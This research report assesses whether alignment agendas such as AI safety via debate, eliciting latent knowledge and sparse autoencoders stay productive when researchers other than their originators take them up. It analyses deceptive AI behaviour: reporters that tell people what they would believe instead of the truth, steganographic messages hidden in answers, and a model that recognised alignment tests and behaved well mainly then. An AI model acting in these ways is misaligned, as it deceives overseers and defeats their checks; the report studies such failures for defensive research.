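# Whether AI alignment research agendas stay productive when people other than their originators take them up

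## What it means for an alignment agenda to spread beyond its originators

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of the technical work belongs to research agendas, which one person or a small team sets out in a paper or a long online post and which other groups, sometimes many, then take up. It is easier to see that an agenda has spread than to judge whether the later work was as good as the early work. The answer bears on whether the early work was good because the written agenda had a well-posed problem and sensible next steps, or because the people behind it had judgement about what to try next that they never wrote down.

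Whether an agenda stays productive without its originators affects funding and career decisions. If it does, a funder can pay any competent group to work on it, and a newcomer can start from the published text. If it depends on its originators, the funder should back those researchers, and the newcomer should try to get a job with them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, offered newcomers both routes when it announced one of the agendas discussed below. It said it was hiring, and it also offered to answer any question so that readers would understand the work "in enough detail that they could start to do it themselves".

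In this report, an agenda is a research programme with a stated problem, a favoured approach and a list of next steps. An originator is the person or team that first set out the agenda in the form others took up. An adopter is a researcher or group that works on an agenda someone else originated.

### Three agendas

The oldest of the three cases is AI safety via debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, because people can train an AI system by rewarding good answers only as long as they can tell which answers are good. In the game they designed, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that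 holds, a judge can supervise systems far more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory and one small experiment, in which debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier and raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They left most of the experiments to others and closed with requests for future work. Others have since contributed a theoretical model of the game in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), debates between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and debates between language models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, where Irving served as chief scientist, has also based one of its own agendas on the gaps in debate.

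Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem more than a method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model then "knows" something that nobody watching the footage can see, and the problem is how to train it to report that knowledge. An obvious first approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions from the model's internal state, and train it on questions whose answers people already know. Two different reporters would pass that training: a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe. Their answers differ only where the observer is wrong, and in those cases nobody has correct answers to train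 on. ARC wanted a training strategy for which it could find no counterexample, even an unlikely one. It opened the problem to outsiders with a prize contest in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals by ARC's count. Another research group, EleutherAI, also took up the problem, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits ARC with identifying it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for reading the inside of a neural network. A network's individual units, its neurons, often respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many of them. An SAE is a second network that tries to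 undo this packing. It rewrites the first network's activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct $x$ accurately and penalises it for activity in the $f_i$, so that only a few are active at once. Each of these units is a latent, and researchers hope that a latent matches one concept a person can understand. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, took a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs on it with up to 131,072 latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, credit that paper with sparking a large body of follow-up work, along with a parallel one by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which other papers usually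 cite under Cunningham's name. The follow-up ranges from new training methods to public collections of trained SAEs and benchmarks for comparing them.

### Who originated sparse autoencoders?

Debate's originators are easy to name. ELK's are slightly harder, because ARC noted that ELK's core difficulty is close to an existing problem, ontology identification, and claimed to add only a more precise discussion and many candidate approaches. ARC still counts as the originator, since adopters worked from its statement of the problem. The originators of SAEs are much harder to identify.

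The underlying mathematics came from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their work on sparse coding in 1996. Natural language researchers later applied similar methods to word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), and Bricken and colleagues list one group among them that had already used a sparse autoencoder. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, learned a single dictionary of directions for all 12 layers of the language model BERT. One direction responded to the word "left" when it meant leaving. A simple classifier using only this direction's activation identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech.

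A published demonstration on a language model existed two years before the wave, though how much it left to do is somewhat disputed. Bricken and colleagues describe the 2021 dictionary as undercomplete, meaning that it has fewer directions than the space has dimensions, which would make it a poor fit for superposition, but Yun and colleagues write that their dictionary typically has more directions than dimensions.

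Some of the work that led to the wave dates from 2022, when Anthropic published a study of superposition in toy models that named dictionary learning as one of three possible ways of dealing with it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried a very simple version. For their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial activations out of known features, trained a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, and were slightly surprised to find that it recovered the features. Their results on a real language model were much less clear. They published anyway so that others could build on the work in parallel, and thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for his comments. A follow-up post, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, explains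 that the team had not had much time for the project since.

Other people did have time to pursue the work. According to Bricken and colleagues, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben replicated part of the report and moved on to a six-layer language model, and their manuscript was out by the time Anthropic's paper appeared in October 2023. Sharkey is a co-author of the paper by Huben and colleagues. The Anthropic team called this work a parallel investigation and credited Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

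The history of SAE research supports different conclusions depending on who counts as its originator. If it is Sharkey's team, then Anthropic's paper, probably the best-known work in the area, is a success by an adopter. If it is Anthropic, because of the toy-model study, then the successful adopters are the people at Conjecture and their collaborators. If it is Yun and Olshausen, then everything now called "SAE research" was done without the originators, and the agenda clearly stayed productive after others took it up.

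The definition above places the agenda's origin in 2022 and 2023, because others took up the form it had then. The cautious reading is to count all the teams of those two years as originators, and to treat a later paper as originator-free only if nobody from those teams contributed to it. Sharkey's team posted rough results, ran short of time, and saw others carry the idea further within a year, but this reading counts that handover as the originators' own work.

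### Degrees of absence

Originators are rarely just present or absent. Four steps cover most cases:

1. An originator is an author of the new work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, revised the theory of debate at Google DeepMind, five years and one employer after the original, but Irving is still on the paper.
2. An originator manages or advises the work. Irving told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, in June 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes into OpenAI, where she ran debates between human volunteers and found a serious flaw in the method. (Christiano co-wrote part of that work, so some of it belongs one step up.)
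3. The adopters trained under an originator or used to work with one, who has no part in the new project.
4. There is no tie, and the adopters have only what the originators published.

The middle steps matter because people might pass on tacit knowledge through them, the know-how that people pick up by working together and that written accounts leave out. They might also pass on research taste, or judgement about which problems, definitions and experiments are worth pursuing. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this field talks, calls it "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". This definition is a little circular but captures how people use the term.

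In *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, Africa (2026) writes that on more than a few projects, a direction he did not much want to pursue ended up being the important one, and that Irving's remarks often change how he thinks. This is one admirer's testimony, and he considers but dismisses the possibility that he is overrating Irving. But if he is even roughly right, an adviser can redirect a project without appearing in its author list. Author lists can also overstate involvement, since a famous name sometimes means only a few comments on a draft.

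The ELK contest is hard to place on this scale. Entrants needed no connection to ARC, which would put them at the far end. But ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* let them ask questions in the comments, "no matter how 'dumb'", and send in a rough outline to hear whether it was on track. Entrants who did either had more than the written report to go on.

### What "productive" can mean

The other half of the question is what the adopters produced. At least five things about that work are worth measuring separately, because a single grade would hide most of what is interesting.

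- Whether adopters had ideas that the originators lacked. ARC wrote this into its prize terms: $5,000 for any proposal that got past the known counterexamples, and up to $50,000 for one that ARC had not considered and that looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.
- Gains on the agenda's own metrics. For SAEs a common one is how accurately the latents reconstruct the original activations, and for debate it is how often the judge picks the right answer.
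- Usefulness against strong baselines, meaning the best simple alternative at a task somebody cares about. The usual rival to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train directly on a model's activations. The usual rival to debate is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge.
- Correction of errors. Barnes's experiments turned up the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can locate the flaw. That was bad news for debate as it stood and a very good piece of research.
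- Progress on the original problem, which for debate is supervising systems stronger than the judge, and for ELK is getting a model to report what it knows where humans cannot check.

Different measures of an agenda's productivity can disagree badly. Take an invented agenda for catching lies by AI systems. Its originators compute a "candour score" from a model's internal activations and test it on 1,000 planted lies and 1,000 true statements. It gets 70% right. Over two years, other groups refine the score until it gets 95%. Then a student trains a plain word-counting classifier on the same statements, gets 96%, and works out that it succeeds because whoever planted the lies wrote them from a template. The agenda has done very well on its own metric but failed to beat a simple baseline. It has also produced an excellent correction, from someone who may never have met the originators. Nobody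 can show that it has made progress on its original problem, which was to catch lies that nobody planted.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were broadly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score on those metrics is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something real in a trained model, though the result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real there. The originators had partly anticipated this problem. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had looked for a satisfactory measure of success and had not yet found one.

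Asking experienced researchers which work was good may not settle whether an agenda stayed productive, because their judgments can differ widely. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had safety researchers score research proposals and estimated how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's. Before any discussion the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77% on a final set of 92 pairs with a wide gap in scores. A language model had written these proposals and nobody had carried them out, so finished research may well be easier to rank. Still, when specialists agree this little about what is worth doing, an overall verdict on an agenda depends a good deal on whom one asks, whereas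 anyone with the data can check whether a method beat a linear probe.

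## Three answers: the agenda, the people, or the quality of feedback

Alignment researchers have argued that productive research depends on the written agenda, and also that it depends on the people behind the agenda. A third view is that feedback matters more than who does the work, and that research stays good wherever mistakes are found quickly.

Few researchers have argued these positions against each other. The best statements of them come from a contest announcement, a launch post, a podcast and a paper about AI agents, most of which address some other question. But the positions imply different outcomes for ELK, SAEs and debate, so these three cases can count for or against them.

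### The agenda carries the value

ARC said it invited the public to work on ELK because there are very many possible training strategies and "we've only explored a small fraction of them so far". If so, the field needed more people searching, and someone who had never met Christiano could try strategies that ARC had not.

This works only if a stranger can tell a promising strategy from a hopeless one. To make that possible, ARC turned its research method into a game with written rules. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training would produce a reporter that gives wrong answers despite having the information to give right ones. The contest post listed nine features such a world might have. One is that translating the model's knowledge into human terms takes far more computation than simulating what a human would believe,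 so any pressure to use less computation favours a reporter that simulates the human. Another is that the tampering fakes the camera footage so thoroughly that no later action would reveal anything wrong. A proposal had to cope with all nine, or explain why some of them could not occur together.

ARC even wrote down some of its research taste. It told entrants that it suspected better training data would not be enough, and that a solution would probably need a term in the training objective that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. This at least gave newcomers a reason to distrust many tempting ideas.

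But ARC did not claim that the written problem was all a newcomer needed. It admitted that the rules were not fully precise and kept the final say on prizes. It also recommended the worst-case version of ELK as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace" and understand its research more deeply. ARC seems to have believed that strangers could contribute, but would do better after absorbing some of its way of thinking.

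Irving made a more personal version of the argument in his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Reed asked whether safety researchers at AI companies were wrong to be there rather than in government, and Irving said that many of them were, on the margin. He thought they reason roughly like this: "I'm kind of a special snowflake", the only one pursuing this important agenda, so I should stay. He found this too narrow, because the lab would probably "pick up the slack on what I'm doing to some degree".

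The remark is limited evidence that strangers can take up an agenda, because the people picking up the slack would be colleagues at the same company, who may have worked with the departing researcher for years. He was also talking about a few departures, and said it would probably be bad if everyone left at once. He came closer to endorsing transfer to strangers near the end of the interview, when he said that Resolution, the research organisation he had just co-founded, would try to publish its ideas, and that somebody else might take them and solve the problem.

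If the agenda itself makes the work productive, the ELK contest should have brought in ideas ARC had not had, and later groups should have kept to the problem, since ARC stated it so carefully. Groups with no tie to the SAE teams of 2022 and 2023 should have improved the method and found where it fails. Complexity theorists who had never worked with Irving or Christiano should have advanced the theory of debate, since "AI safety via debate" (2018) defined the game and called for follow-up work.

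Some of these expectations are firmer than others, because the three agendas contain different things. ELK offers a precise problem but no method that its originators believed in. SAEs offer a method that anyone with some computing power can follow, but their goal of understanding networks is rather vague. Debate has some of each: a clear problem and a clear method. Adopters should find it easier to get started with a clear method and to stay on course if the problem is clear too.

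### People carry the value

Resolution made the case for people in its June 2026 launch post, which has Irving as first author. It argued that science moves fastest when very talented researchers with "the right combination of taste, context, and ambition" work "in the same building, talking regularly". Part of its reasoning was that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will do so only a handful of times before it arrives.

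The rest of the reason is tacit knowledge. Before researchers can prove clearly stated theorems or run well-specified experiments, somebody must decide which ones are worth the effort. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It says people learn to make such choices through "long experience and intensive mentorship".

ELK shows how much can depend on a definition. ARC asks for a strategy with no counterexamples. A group that asks instead for one that usually works will run different experiments and accept different results, while still calling its subject ELK. Whether this change is sensible or quietly abandons the problem is a question of taste, and the original report can't settle every later case.

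Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, separates taste from technique. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he compares technique to a chemist's skill with pipettes. In machine learning, it means training models, programming well and handling large computing systems. He thinks taste is "probably the hardest one to develop". *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), which he called a rough note that he might not stand by, offers exercises for developing taste, so he evidently thinks practice helps.

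Taste may be slow to learn because researchers get very few lessons in it each year. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment worked, but may wait months to find out whether the project was worth doing. A mentor can judge that much sooner, drawing on experience with projects the student never had to work through. If this explanation is right, mentorship matters because the work itself gives such slow feedback.

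All this shows that good people matter, but not that they need to be the originators. Of the three qualities Resolution lists, a newcomer can bring taste and ambition from another field. Irving is counting on this. He told 80,000 Hours that world-class theorists have "definitional creativity", and that the chance they will carry it over to alignment is high enough for progress to be quick. A theorist who did that would be a very good adopter with no tie to the originators. Originators are hard to replace only if taste is partly specific to an agenda, so that making good choices within it depends on knowing what its founders tried, what they discarded and why. A funder who believes only in general talent has no particular reason to prefer the originators to strong newcomers.

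If taste is local to an agenda's originators, we should find that outsiders in the ELK contest mostly submitted ideas ARC had already considered, and that later groups moved towards easier problems under the same name. We should also find that technically skilled SAE adopters raised the usual scores but were slow to ask whether the scores meant anything. For debate, we should find that the theory stalled while its originators were busy elsewhere and resumed when Irving or Christiano returned to it, and that other groups kept running experiments but on less important questions.

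The evidence for this view is mostly testimony, some of it from interested parties. Resolution was recruiting senior researchers and raising money when it argued for putting senior researchers in one well-funded organisation. It also reports that a shortage of experienced people to found new teams is currently one of the limits on how much funders can spend on alignment. If written agendas were enough, that shortage should matter less. But the shortage may reflect a lack of people who can run an organisation as much as a lack of research taste.

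Taste is also hard to recognise, as the near-chance agreement among the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study suggests. When two people disagree, one may have excellent taste, but a funder has to work out which one and may be tempted to rely on reputation. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, complained about this in a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team. The critic blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah and said that the approach had been too dominant for years. The comment is harsh and offers little support for the charge of worship. Still, a famous originator can attract adopters to an agenda whether or not it is productive, which is one more reason not to judge an agenda by the size of its following.

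### Whether Irving contradicts himself

Irving appears on both sides of this question. In the same month, he said that researchers overrate how much their agendas depend on them and signed a post about gathering the small number of people best placed to do the work.

The two remarks are compatible, mainly because they concern different jobs. His advice about governments was for people at companies that already employ many safety researchers, where one more departure does little harm. The launch post is about bringing the best people together to set new directions in alignment theory, work he thinks the labs hardly do at all. A large AI lab also has much of what Resolution wants, namely talented people who share an office and talk every day. If others at a lab take over a departing researcher's work, that would therefore be some evidence for the launch post's view of how research works.

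A researcher may, however, be the only one on an agenda because nobody else at the company has the taste for it. If that researcher leaves, the company will continue the agenda badly or drop it. Irving's "to some degree" allows for this, and his advice implies that the gain in government is worth the loss. He is also fairly unsentimental about individual agendas. When he invited people with their own agendas to join Resolution, he told 80,000 Hours that it would want to believe in them "to some extent, but not that much", since every agenda there is a long shot.

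### Feedback decides

Resolution's launch post also warns that where research relies on taste, "some mistakes are very hard to catch". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, gives the details. Irving is a co-author, so he has contributed to all three answers. The paper starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, experts agree on what counts as success and people can verify it. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but the dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

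Alignment has several of these. Nobody can safely observe how a very advanced system would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how far the results apply to the real behavior. They must also combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add the job of steering a body of research, which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing. This job is very close to research taste, and they list it among the things that people do unreliably.

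The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Physicists, many of them superb, widely accepted it without supporting evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think that physics recovers from such errors because its hypotheses are easy to test, and that psychology recovers less well because its tests are less conclusive.

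Irving told 80,000 Hours that while DeepMind was developing its Go program AlphaGo, the team trained a version against itself until its rating looked superhuman. A human player then beat it easily, and the team made a change that fixed the problem. The team could see this mistake because the program played badly, but a system with an alignment mistake might look fine until a company deploys it, when it may be too late to fix.

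Bowkis and colleagues compare human researchers with AI agents and don't discuss originators and adopters, but their reasoning applies fairly well to them. An adopter with mediocre judgement soon finds out about a mistake when tests are quick and decisive, but if tests are slow or inconclusive, even an originator with excellent judgement and everyone who follows them can stay wrong for years.

The point about shared assumptions is particularly relevant to an agenda that has spread. The paper gives a hypothetical example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all depend on the same framework for understanding how such systems behave. Someone who treats them as independent will be very reassured, but if the framework is wrong, all ten may fail together. Groups that adopt an agenda usually adopt its definitions and metrics, so if a metric is bad, thirty groups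 reporting progress on it may provide little more evidence than the first group did.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, has tried to organise its work around better feedback. In the year before its December 2025 post, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and began to measure its progress with proxy tasks. The post defines these as objective tasks that give empirical feedback and track progress towards the real goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would make you believe that you had got closer to the goal. The team now aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise.

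The team says it is "easy to fool ourselves" and uses its own SAE research as the example. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by the usual reconstruction scores. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a better score meant for the usefulness of SAEs. The team learned far more from trying SAEs on proxy tasks, and cut back the work as a result. These were experienced specialists with the resources of one of the world's largest AI companies, so a shortage of talent or computing power is not a good explanation for the delay. Their account is retrospective and comes in a post arguing for proxy tasks, but it is more credible because they are admitting their own mistake.

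On this account, feedback can partly substitute for taste. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* says that curiosity-driven projects require more taste than projects built around a proxy task, and advises people whose explorations repeatedly fail to switch to proxy tasks. It makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explores freely and finds objective tasks useful mostly as a final check. The post describes that team as unusually successful and expresses doubt that many readers could work the same way.

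Quick feedback can still be wrong, as it was for the invented candour score. The post advises researchers to keep attacking their own work and to replace a proxy that has stopped tracking the goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that mostly agrees with the post, says its central gap is that it never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped working.

A real case in the same post shows how hard that can be. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The first result was quick to get, but someone had to doubt it even though it was good news. So even with fast feedback, a group needs judgement about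 which tests to trust, and people who take up an agenda may adopt its tests without knowing when to doubt them.

The other worry is that fast feedback favours small questions. One commenter on the post argued that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and says its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The risk is that groups taking up someone else's agenda will produce a long series of solid, checkable results without addressing the problem its originators cared about.

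If the quality of feedback decides whether an agenda stays productive, the quality of the research should vary more with the task than with the people. ELK proposals should have been at their best while ARC was answering them with counterexamples. Later ELK research should have been more likely to go wrong, since nobody has the correct answers in the cases that matter most. SAE researchers should have improved reconstruction quickly but stayed unsure for a long time whether SAEs were useful, until someone compared them with a simple alternative, and it should hardly matter who did so. Theorists anywhere should be able to extend the proofs about debate, because others can check a proof. Debate experiments should be informative where the experimenter knows the right answer, and much less informative about systems that are more capable than their judge. Where feedback is poor, the originators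 should do little better than anyone else, which is the prediction that differs most sharply from a belief in local taste.

### The cruxes

The ELK contest is the most direct test of whether outsiders add ideas, but counting prizes would overstate how much they added, since ARC also offered money for promising ideas it had already considered and for clarifying the problem. A better measure is how many ideas were new to ARC, and whether they came from people who knew its researchers. Many new ideas from strangers would be good evidence that a written problem is enough for outsiders to contribute. A low number would be harder to interpret, because strangers may have lacked research taste, or ARC may have already explored more of the good strategies than it thought.

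**Do adopters keep to the problem?** Adopters can have good reasons to change the problem. A group might set aside ARC's worst case because it has reasons to expect real models to be easier, and that could show good research taste. The change becomes a concern if the group doesn't notice it, or if later readers mistake a result on the easier problem for progress on the harder one. A plain statement in the paper of what was given up is some evidence that the choice was deliberate.

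Adopters' improvements to SAE scores barely help us choose between the three views, because all three predict them. A stated method invites improvement, the technical skill required is common, and reconstruction scores arrive quickly. The views make different predictions about who first asked whether SAEs were useful and how long that took. If the hard tests came mainly from people close to the originators, that would favour local taste. If they came from across the field once the right comparison was available, feedback looks like the better explanation.

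**Does theory need the originator?** The strength of the evidence depends on whether an outsider contributes a proof or a definition. Proving a theorem that someone else has stated is a well-defined task, and even a firm believer in local taste can expect a good outsider to manage it. A new account of what debate should guarantee, from someone with no tie to Irving or Christiano, would be much stronger evidence that the agenda can do without them. The absence of one would be weaker evidence that it needs them, because few theorists have tried. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the world has not yet treated alignment as a problem worth its best researchers, and that the right definitions may be fairly shallow.

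## Whether outsiders found new ideas: the ELK prize of 2022

Entrants to the ELK contest faced both a technical problem and ARC's way of arguing about it, which was to look for a counterexample to each proposed strategy. ARC had already found one for every strategy of its own. What we can learn about outsiders from an entry depends on how these arguments work, so this section goes through a few in detail.

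### The diamond in the vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building whose sensors, traps and other machinery protect a diamond. The owner can watch a camera feed but can't work out how to operate the machinery, so she trains an AI to do it. A predictor forecasts the footage each possible sequence of actions would produce, and the AI picks a sequence whose footage looks good.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The sequence with the best footage might stop a thief, but it might also swap the diamond for a fake or cover the lens with a picture. The predictor can only predict the footage after a swap if its internal state somehow reflects the swap. Christiano and colleagues train the reporter to report whether the diamond is still in the room, using cases where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens.

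To show exactly how this fails, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable's probabilities depend on another's. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. Write $z$ for the state of the predictor's net, $v$ for the footage (including the predicted part) and $a$ for the actions. The direct translator and the human simulator then answer a question $q$ differently:

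$$\text{direct translator: } q(T(z)) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } q(H(v,a))$$

Here $T$ translates the predictor's variables into the human's, and $H$ is what a person would infer from the footage and the actions. People made the training labels from the same footage and actions, so the labels are values of $q(H(v,a))$. If every label is correct, both reporters get a perfect score. If even one is wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the honest reporter.

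One fix is to have a human operator run the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that still uses human concepts but reasons with them as well as possible, and so checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the honest one on any trick a human operator can think of, but fails when the AI later exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

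The builder can then give people AI assistants that help them do science, so that the operator learns about transistors too. ARC objects that acquiring some kinds of knowledge by training a large network may take fewer resources than any process of inquiry that people can follow. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more resources than training the unaligned system, and within that limit the assisted humans may still lack some of the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues thought debate had the same limitation, and that ELK would remain a problem even if every other difficulty with debate were solved.

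Better data alone therefore looked unpromising, and ARC turned to the training objective. One option is to penalise complicated reporters. This would favour an honest reporter if translating the predictor's information about where the diamond is were simpler than simulating a person. But if the predictor's representation of the world is vast and very unlike a human's, translating it could be more complicated, and the penalty would favour a reporter that simulates a person. Most of the contest's prizewinning ideas are attempts to find a better penalty.

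### What the prizes rewarded

A prize meant only that an entry got past the known counterexamples, and ARC would still find a new one that defeated it. When ARC posted another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to address that too. ARC also gave a total of $11,000 to four people who had made proposals before the contest opened.

By mid-January the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) announced $70,000 in awards and gives the number of winners as eight, but lists only seven. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

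The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each (*ELK prize results*, 2022). The awards totalled $274,000, and the 32 prizes averaged about $7,800.

Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a strong idea it had not considered. This is probably the best single piece of evidence on whether outsiders found an important new idea, and it suggests that ARC thought none did. But the judging was rough. ARC apologised for "fuzzy judgment calls" and for slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to go back and correct mistakes.

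### A reporter that another AI can use

The most popular prizewinning idea grew out of a simpler one, which was that training should perhaps reward a reporter whose answers vary more. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, the camera shows the same thing as when the diamond is safe. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator tells them apart.

This fails because random answers also vary. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick any possible world that fits the footage, then describe that world. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got only an honourable mention.

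The improved version rewards the reporter for giving answers that are useful to a second AI, which usually has limited computing power. In the most common form, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter scores well when the guesses are good. Honest answers should help much more than random ones, because the second AI can infer a lot about what is happening inside the predictor from learning that the diamond is gone.

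But a reporter can also help the second AI by hiding a message in its answers (steganography). It might vary its phrasing without changing the meaning, or encode the message in its answers to questions whose answers people don't know. With twenty such yes-or-no questions, it could send any of about a million messages while still giving the human simulator's answer about the diamond. ARC thought that hidden channels like these are essentially always available, and entries that failed because of them also got honourable mentions.

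Stronger entries blocked the easy ways for the reporter to hide a message in its answers. Some allowed only a small set of answers, and others checked answers against one another so that the reporter could not make up each one separately. To break these entries, ARC needed a reporter that describes a complete and consistent world and hides its message in details that the footage leaves open. ARC's simple example of such a detail was what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which has no bearing on any other answer.

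A designer can avoid asking about the moon, but open details are much harder to avoid when someone may have tampered with the camera, because footage that might be fake doesn't settle what is in the room. Whether tampering has happened is then an open detail too, so the reporter could use the answer people most need as part of its code. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could in general do this with a feasible amount of computation, but it could imagine cases where one could, and that was enough under its rules. These entries won prizes because this required a substantially more pessimistic assumption about the world.

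### A reporter that changes smoothly

ARC credited only one prizewinner, Marks, with the other idea worth following in full. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in place, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the tenth attempt is the first in which the screen goes up entirely between two frames.

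Almost nothing about the world differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both. The human simulator's answer for attempts one to nine is that the diamond is gone, because a viewer would have seen the screen going up. On the tenth, its answer changes to the diamond being there. Training could discourage such jumps by penalising the reporter when its answers are far apart for two cases in which the predictor's internal states are very close.

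This works only if similar internal states correspond to similar worlds. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely changes the list, but it changes the diamond from safe to stolen. An honest reporter's answer must then change sharply, so the reporter is penalized, and a human simulator may well be smoother.

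The builder might ask the predictor to learn a smoother representation of the world. ARC doubted that one always exists, and pointed out that the world can also be abrupt. For example, a tiny change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC said it had neither seen nor found a version of smoothness that reliably favours the honest reporter. It also noted that earlier writing had discussed a similar intuition.

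### The other prizewinning ideas

The remaining families of prizewinning proposals, each with the reply that broke it, were these:

- Six entrants wanted to penalise a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations, but it can take fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.
- Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous entrant, wanted to compress the predictor's state until it could answer questions but no longer gave away what a human would believe, but the most efficient compression might itself begin by simulating the human.
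- Abram Demski wanted to use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, as if some answer had been different, and have people judge whether the consequences made sense, but a bad reporter could detect the editing and play along.
- Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting from one so simple that honesty is easiest, but a stronger predictor may add an entirely new way of modelling the world, and simulation may be the easier thing to learn for the new part.
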